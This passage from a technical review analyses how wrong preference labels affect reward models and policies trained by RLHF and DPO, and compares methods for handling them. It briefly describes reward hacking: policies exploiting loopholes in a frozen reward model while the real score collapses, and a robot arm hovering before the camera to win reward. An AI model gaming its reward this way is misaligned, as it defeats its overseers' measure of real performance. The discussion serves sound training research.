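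Ibarz and colleagues found the same kind of failure without injecting any label errors. They took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, stopped updating it and trained a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found loopholes in the reward model. They saw lasting failures of this kind only when the labelling had stopped. A wrong label is therefore more dangerous when no later comparisons can expose its effects.

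Low accuracy doesn't always produce a bad policy. In Enduro, the reward model had by far the worst fit to its training labels relative to the best possible fit. It failed to distinguish many similar clips that differed by a point or so. But it learned to predict lower reward for crashes, its predictions followed the game score closely over longer stretches, and the policy drove better than the human expert. In Q\*bert, a reward model trained on human labels missed small differences within short clips but matched the score well over 1,000 steps.

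### Policies trained on noisy comparisons

Gao and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect the policy itself. They used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of chatbot answers, corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels, and trained a model with 770 million parameters by DPO. They counted how often the gold reward model scored the trained model's output above the original model's. This win rate is 50% if training has no effect.

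Until about 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45%, but training on completely random labels made it worse than before.

This pattern follows from the number of labels needed. Raising the error rate from 0% to 10% is like losing about a third of the data, while raising it from 30% to 40% is like losing three quarters of what remains. An increase late in training therefore does much more harm if the error rate was already high.

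Together with Shen and colleagues' results, these results are only thin evidence that policies are more sensitive to wrong labels than reward model accuracy is. Both studies found fairly mild effects below 30%, they used different data and models, and DPO has no separate reward model whose accuracy Gao and colleagues could have reported. A fair test would measure both the accuracy of each reward model and the true reward of the policy trained on it in the same experiment.

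### Errors on near-ties

Errors on near-ties should do less harm than the same number of random flips. Preferring an answer that is worse by 0.1 does little harm, and the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for such mistakes, while it gives very little probability to flips on pairs where one option is far better.

Gao and colleagues compared labels flipped at random with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, adjusting the formula's sensitivity until the overall error rate was the same. In a third version, they added random errors to the gold scores before comparing them, which, like the Bradley-Terry formula, makes mistakes most likely on close pairs. The win rates did not differ significantly, and they conclude that the number of errors matters but the type does not.

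That conclusion may be too strong. To make the formula mislabel 10% of the summary pairs, they divided each reward gap by 0.4, so a pair with a gap of 2 got the wrong label less than 1% of the time. To reach 40%, they had to divide by 3.9, and the same pair got the wrong label 37% of the time. At that rate, the errors were no longer confined to near-ties and looked much like random flips. The two types of error did differ at low error rates, but neither did much harm there, so a difference in harm would have been hard to detect. The win rate also counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so it doesn't capture the main reason to expect near-tie errors to be less harmful.

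Enduro suggests the opposite, since the reward model failed on many near-ties and the policy still drove well. Afsharrad and colleagues' mild alteration is consistent with this. It moved every label by one point, which turned about half of the "slightly better" and "slightly worse" labels into ties, and accuracy hardly changed. However, turning a close comparison into a tie removes its information rather than reversing it.

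Near-ties matter more once they are all that is left to learn from. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can lose by always choosing the option that the reward model scores highest. Apart from a constant, the limit is

(squared error of the reward model)^(1 / (3 − 2α))

where α is close to 1 if the best option nearly always wins clearly and close to 0 if near-ties may be common. With a squared error of 0.01, this expression is 0.01 when α is close to 1 and 0.22 when α is close to 0. A reward model of the same quality therefore comes with a much weaker guarantee when the best options are hard to tell apart. It is only an upper limit, so the actual loss may be far smaller.

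### Errors late in training

None of these experiments concentrated its injected errors in the late rounds, so they can't show whether late errors do more harm than early ones. There are reasons to expect either result.

Suppose a reward model learns from ten rounds of 200 comparisons, and 100 of the 2,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random and evenly spread, 5% of each round is wrong, and its 200 labels are worth about 162 correct ones. If all 100 errors fall at random in the last round, half of that round's labels are wrong, so its 200 labels carry no information, while the other 1,800 are all correct. The second case gives the reward model more information overall, equivalent to 1,800 correct labels rather than about 1,620, but none about the newest behaviour, which the policy will change next.

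Late errors also leave less time for the kind of correction seen in the Atari runs, and errors in the final round leave no time for it. The simulated walkers trained on human labels fell behind only after labelling had stopped, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

On the other hand, if late errors fall mostly on near-ties, each one may do little harm, and the policy might stop improving rather than get worse. Systematic errors would be more serious because they could steadily push a good policy in the wrong direction.

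Im and Li suggest that if some labels are more likely to be wrong than others, only the average error rate matters. They base this on a count of the wrong labels and assume that all examples come from the same two groups. Their argument therefore doesn't show whether the claim holds in a training loop, where late clips differ from early ones and errors may cluster on particular behaviour.

An experiment with a synthetic annotator could test timing and near-ties together. Every version would contain the same number of wrong labels, say 10% of the total:

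| Version | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Spread, random | 10% of all labels in every round |
| Late, random | 30% of the labels in the last third of the comparisons |
| Spread, near-ties | Half of the labels on the closest 20% of pairs in every round |
| Late, near-ties | Half of the labels on the closest 60% of pairs in the last third |

The near-tie versions flip half of the labels on the closest pairs, as guessing would. To reach the same total number of wrong labels, the last version has to count most of the late pairs as "closest", so some of them may not be near-ties. A lower overall rate of wrong labels, such as 5%, would make the comparison cleaner.

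Both late versions can continue from the same saved run with correct labels, which saves computing time and removes one source of chance variation. After labelling stops, each policy should train for a long time before the experimenter measures its true reward, because flaws in the reward model may not show up right away. If the late versions end up clearly worse than the spread ones, a low average error rate over the whole run is weak evidence that the final policy is good.

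## Reducing wrong labels and allowing for them in training

Each method of handling wrong labels helps with some kinds of error and does little about others, so the choice of method should depend on where the errors occur.

| Response | Errors it helps with | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per comparison | Random flips | Two to three times the labour |
| A tie or skip option | Near-ties | Fewer decided comparisons |
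| A noise term in the loss | Random flips | Distorted scores if the assumed rate is wrong |
| Filtering or flipping labels | Errors on pairs the reward model already ranks correctly | Loss of correct labels on new behaviour |
| Expert re-labelling of chosen pairs | Systematic errors | Expert time |
| Using comparisons to improve demonstrations | Flawed demonstrations with unreliable comparisons | Needs demonstrations, and has had few tests |

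### Several labels for each comparison

If three annotators judge the same pair and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

| Error rate of one label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% |

Taking the majority of three labels halves a 20% error rate but hardly changes a 45% one, so it helps very little on near-ties. Suppose 30% of a round's pairs are near-ties with 45% errors and the rest have 10% errors, for an overall rate of 20.5%. Three labels per pair would cut that rate to 11% if all pairs were equally hard, but here they cut it only to 15%, and nearly 90% of the remaining errors are on near-ties.

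Asking a third person only when the first two disagree gives the same majority as always asking three. With 20% errors, it takes 2.3 labels per pair on average instead of 3.

Even so, the money is often better spent on labeling new pairs. As a rough rule, a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² correct labels. At a 20% error rate, three single labels on different pairs are therefore worth 1.08 correct labels, while a majority of three on one pair is worth only 0.63. Repeated labels make more sense for test pairs, where each label has to be right, or when new clips are expensive. In training, a two-to-one vote can be entered as y(A) = 2/3 and y(B) = 1/3, which records that the pair was close. Keeping only the pairs with high agreement is riskier, since it gave worse results than random pairs on two of the three walker tasks.

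### Ties and skips

A tie option prevents guesses on near-ties at no extra labelling cost, but annotators may use it to avoid effort on pairs they could have judged.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, provide some evidence that ties do little harm to training. They trained PEBBLE with two of B-Pref's annotators, the Oracle and Equal. Equal labels close pairs as ties. PEBBLE scored higher with ties on the walker (931 against 877), the four-legged robot (743 against 620) and a hammering task (53% success against 37%), and reached 100% with both annotators on a button-pressing task. Each task had only five runs and the scores varied a lot, so the advantage may be due to chance. Neither annotator made mistakes, so the test leaves out the main benefit of a tie option for people, which is that they guess less often.

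### A noise term in the loss

A reward model can allow for random flips if its loss assumes that some labels are wrong. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers A, and p is the chance of a flip, the probability of a label for A is

(1 − 2p)P + p

The Atari study used 0.9P + 0.05, which corresponds to the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

The noise term mainly reduces the influence of labels that contradict a large score difference. At a difference of 5, the slope of the loss for such a label is 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 0.11 with the noise term. At a difference of 1, the slope falls only from 0.73 to 0.61, so the reward model can still learn from labels on pairs with similar scores.

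The constant causes trouble if it stays at 0.05 while the real flip rate rises. The loss then accounts for the extra contradictions by moving the scores closer together:

| Labels actually flipped | Learned gap when the true gap is 5 | Learned gap when the true gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.64 |

At 20%, the large gap is only two and a half times the small one, rather than five times.

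Setting the constant too high causes the opposite problem. If 5% of labels are flipped but the loss assumes 20%, an option that wins 75% of its comparisons gets a lead of 2.4 instead of 1.25. If it wins more than 80%, no finite lead fits the labels, and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

The right constant is the error rate on pairs with wide gaps, since the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for mistakes on near-ties. In the earlier example of 180 decided comparisons, the error rate was 10% overall but 2.5% on the widest gaps. Using 10% would count the near-tie errors twice. Each feedback round can also have its own constant if the store records each label's round.

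Label smoothing resembles the Atari study's noise term but shifts the estimated preference in the opposite direction. It replaces the targets 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05. Suppose everyone would prefer option A, but 30% of the labels are flipped, so A wins only 70% of them. The noise term raises the estimated preference for A to 72%, while smoothing lowers the target to 68%. Smoothing can stop a reward model from becoming overconfident, but it pulls the estimate further toward 50%, as flipped labels already do. When Cheng and colleagues flipped 30% of labels, smoothing made almost no difference to PEBBLE's results.

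### How RIME selects labels

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, uses the reward model's predictions to look for wrong labels. It relies on an observation from other machine learning work that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. When the annotator preferred one option, RIME tests the label using the ordinary loss, −ln of the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice.

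1. Before any labelling, the robot explores and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions. The reward model learns to predict this bonus, so it does not start from random values.
2. After each feedback session, the program calculates the loss of every label in the store.
3. It trusts labels whose loss is below −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs. Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The multiplier β falls from 3 to 1 during training.
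4. It flips labels whose loss is above 3 ln 10, or 6.9. The reward model gives the annotator's choice less than a 1 in 1,000 chance on these pairs.
5. It leaves out the labels in between, but keeps them in the store and checks them again at the next session.
6. It trains the reward model on the trusted and flipped labels, then updates ρ.

If every correct label has a loss of at most 0.1, the reward model gives the better option at least a 90% chance on every pair, so a wrong label must have a loss of at least 2.35. The first part of the threshold comes from this bound. The βs term adds tolerance, because correct labels on new behaviour can also have high losses.

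The argument fails for near-ties. If the reward model gives the better option a 55% chance of being preferred, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong one has a loss of 0.80, so no loss threshold can reliably separate correct labels from wrong ones.

With 30% of labels flipped at random, RIME did much better than PEBBLE, the method on which it builds:

| Method | Walker score | Four-legged robot score | Button-press success | Hammer success |
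|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE without the highest-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The third method gradually increased the share of labels it dropped, up to 30%. It got most of RIME's benefit on two tasks, but the 30% limit matched the true error rate, which a real project would have to estimate.

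RIME still needed more labels to cope with more errors. With 500 labels, its walker score fell from 909 at 10% errors to 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels raised the score at 30% errors to 741. The initial training of the reward model also mattered. With few labels and 10% errors on the walker, RIME's filter scored 688 without that training, no better than PEBBLE's 749.

Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for a robot learning to backflip. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a hand-written reward, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do repeated backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. Some of the contradictions may have arisen because the students wanted a different behavior from the one the reward favored, so the test does not show that RIME found 40 mistakes.

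### Correcting labels by preference strength

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, each with the examples in a different order. They defined the strength of a preference as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

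To check this measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set, which they sorted by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. If GPT-4's labels are treated as correct, flipping the human labels in the lowest group would raise their accuracy from 16.4% to 83.6%, but flipping those near zero would make them slightly less accurate.

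They therefore tried different treatments for different pairs: flipping the weakest 10% of labels, smoothing all labels with negative strength, and adding a margin that trains the reward model to give a larger score difference on pairs with a stronger preference.

The benefits varied by type of prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared a policy trained after flipping 10% of labels with one trained on the original data. The policy trained on flipped labels won 66% of comparisons and lost 10% on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, but won 20% and lost 20% on ordinary requests for help. The original annotators often had to choose between two bad answers in the harmless data, so flipping may have made the standard more consistent instead of correcting mistakes. A GPT-4 model was the judge in both the label check and the final test.

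Choosing a method by its accuracy on the original validation labels would have led to the wrong choice. The reward models trained without flipping or smoothing were the most accurate on these labels, but on GPT-4's labels, and on pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed, their results fluctuated more and were worse overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that those models had learned some of the noise that the original validation labels shared with the training data.

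### What flipping did for the policy

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a simpler correction on two datasets. They trained one reward model on all the human labels, then flipped every label for which it scored the rejected answer higher. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in the Reddit summaries. They trained policies by DPO on each version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the outputs with those of the model before DPO:

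| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each test had about 4,000 prompts, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 4.7-point gain but could easily explain the 0.8-point gain. The gains could also vary if the policies were retrained. The results suggest that the flips corrected more labels than they made wrong in the first dataset, but they do not show that a quarter of the original labels were wrong.

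Xu and colleagues then used the flipped labels as the ground truth for their main experiments, including the simulated human annotations. Their method starts with labels from an AI model, uses a reward model to find doubtful ones, and sends only those to people. After five rounds, accuracy on Anthropic's data rose from 75.0% to 87.7% with this human checking, but only to 75.7% without it. A reward model therefore seems better at finding labels for people to check than at correcting a dataset on its own. The 87.7% probably overstates accuracy by human standards, because a reward model had already removed the human labels that were hardest for it to predict.

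### Correct labels that look wrong

A reward model can contradict a label because the reward model is wrong. This is most likely when the policy has found a loophole. Suppose a robot arm learns to hover between the object and the camera, and the reward model scores this 8 points above a real grasp. An annotator with a better view correctly prefers the grasp. That label has a loss of 8, above RIME's limit of 6.9, so RIME would flip it and train the reward model to favour hovering even more.

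Filtering may become more dangerous late in training, because RIME's tolerance falls as β shrinks while the newest comparisons show behaviour that the reward model has been trained on least. In the Atari runs, new labels of this kind corrected the reward model's overrating of a behaviour. Filtering can also remove the preferences of a minority, such as users who want short answers.

Experts can check a random sample of the labels marked for flipping. They can treat the newest round as a separate group, because an average over all rounds could hide new, correct labels among many old mistakes. If 80 out of 100 sampled labels in a group are wrong, flipping the group leaves about 20% errors. If 20 are wrong, keeping the original labels is better. If about half are wrong, the group carries little information and the team can leave it out.

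Pan and colleagues' method drops ratings that conflict with the reward model's predictions for similar answers. In tests with injected errors, it worked best when the share of data removed was about equal to the error rate, so about 20% was removed when 20% of ratings were wrong. They warn that the method may fail if errors follow a consistent pattern, such as annotators always overrating long answers. Because the method uses ratings of single answers, this rule may not carry over exactly to comparisons.

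### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Random flips are an easy test for a filter because many fall on pairs that the reward model ranks confidently. Li and colleagues gave RIME eight kinds of error that depended on the clips or on the reward model's predictions. The table shows the scores for three of them and for random flips, with 30% of labels wrong:

| Where the wrong labels fall | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
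|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with close predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs with different forces at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |

Errors on pairs with close predicted rewards are hard to filter because their loss is only about 0.69, the value at a predicted chance of 50%. They seriously hurt performance on the cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but not on the walker. The scores are averages of five runs with standard deviations of about 70 to 230, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

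Eight kinds of error were tested on three robots, giving 24 cases. RIME scored lower than it did with random flips in 20 of them at a 10% error rate, 11 at 20%, and 18 at 30%. Tests with random flips alone can therefore make a filter look more reliable than it is.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods without a filter. RIME came first in 6% of cases on the cheetah, 37% on the walker and 44% on the four-legged robot. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so by that standard RIME did badly on the cheetah and fairly well on the other two. Li and colleagues instead treat the results as a sign that methods without a filter often do better.

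Errors that depend on the clips being compared can also be less harmful than random ones. When a small AI model labelled images of a pole balancing on a cart, 45.8% of its labels were wrong, mostly on near-identical images. The policy still learned to balance the pole reasonably well, scoring −201, where zero is best. With the same share of labels flipped at random, it scored −2,237. This supports the idea that errors on near-ties do less damage, at least in a simple task where the remaining labels are informative.

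### Using comparisons to improve demonstrations

Before a language model trains on comparisons, it usually learns to imitate written answers, called demonstrations. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use unreliable comparisons to improve those demonstrations instead of training a policy on the comparisons directly:

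1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, which it has not seen.
4. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstration if the new answer wins, starting with the most confident choices and changing at most 15% of the dataset per round.

They then train a fresh model on the revised demonstrations and repeat the process. If a round replaces 150 of 1,000 demonstrations and 20% of the replacements are wrong, 120 demonstrations improve and 30 get worse. A wrong comparison puts one poor answer in the data, but it does not create a reward that the policy can keep optimizing.

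Ye and colleagues compared refining the demonstrations with DPO, using small language models to write flawed demonstrations and make flawed comparisons for larger ones. DPO produced little or no improvement. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy picked up errors from the comparisons. With a strong penalty, it could not change enough to unlearn the flaws in the demonstrations. Refining the demonstrations gave better results in all four set-ups, which covered maths, database code and following instructions safely. Replacing demonstrations without using any comparisons made the model worse, so the comparisons helped even though they were unreliable.

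The method also beat DPO in a test with people. Workers had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest in nature, and another replaced that explanation with a model's correct answer. But the results looked most like the simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so the test is weak evidence about what happens when people often choose the worse answer.

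The study did not test a separate reward model with reinforcement learning. When the demonstrations and comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary. Refinement would not correct a bias that annotators share, because annotators who favour padded answers would gradually fill the demonstrations with padding.

### A run whose error rate has doubled

Suppose experts check 400 decided comparisons from an early round and 400 from a late one, and the error rate has risen from 10% to 20%. The team can pay for 3,000 more judgements. Two different changes could produce the same rise:

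| Round | Share of near-ties | Errors on near-ties | Errors on other pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Late, harder pairs | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Late, more random flips | 20% | 35% | 16% | 20% |

If the pairs have become harder, the team should try a tie option first. Assume that annotators are guessing on half of the near-ties and would call a tie on those if they could:

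| Use of 3,000 judgements | Decided comparisons | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair, no ties | 3,000 | 20% |
| Majority of three, no ties | 1,000 | 16% |
| One label per pair, ties allowed | 2,100 | 7% |

The noise term can stay at 0.05, because the error rate on the other pairs has not changed. Filtering by loss would help little, because wrong labels on near-ties have losses close to those of correct ones. A trial on a few hundred pairs would show whether annotators also mark easy pairs as ties.

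If random flips have increased, the team should first fix the labelling, for example by replacing a confusing interface or giving annotators shorter sessions. If that brings the error rate back to 10%, the team would get 3,000 comparisons at that rate. Taking a majority vote, with a third label only where two annotators disagree, would yield about 1,300 comparisons with roughly 12% errors. For the labels already collected in the bad round, the team can change the noise term to about 0.68P + 0.16. It can also try a filter that marks labels for flipping and have an expert check the marked labels.

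Neither plan suits a systematic error. If 60 of the 80 wrong labels in the late audit favour the longer answer, the team should rewrite the instructions and have experts re-label pairs that differ greatly in length. Re-labelling 300 such pairs at three to five minutes each would take 15 to 25 hours.

The team can then audit the next round to see whether the change worked. With 400 comparisons per round, it would almost certainly detect a fall from 20% back to 10%. It would need about 900 to reliably detect a fall to 15%.
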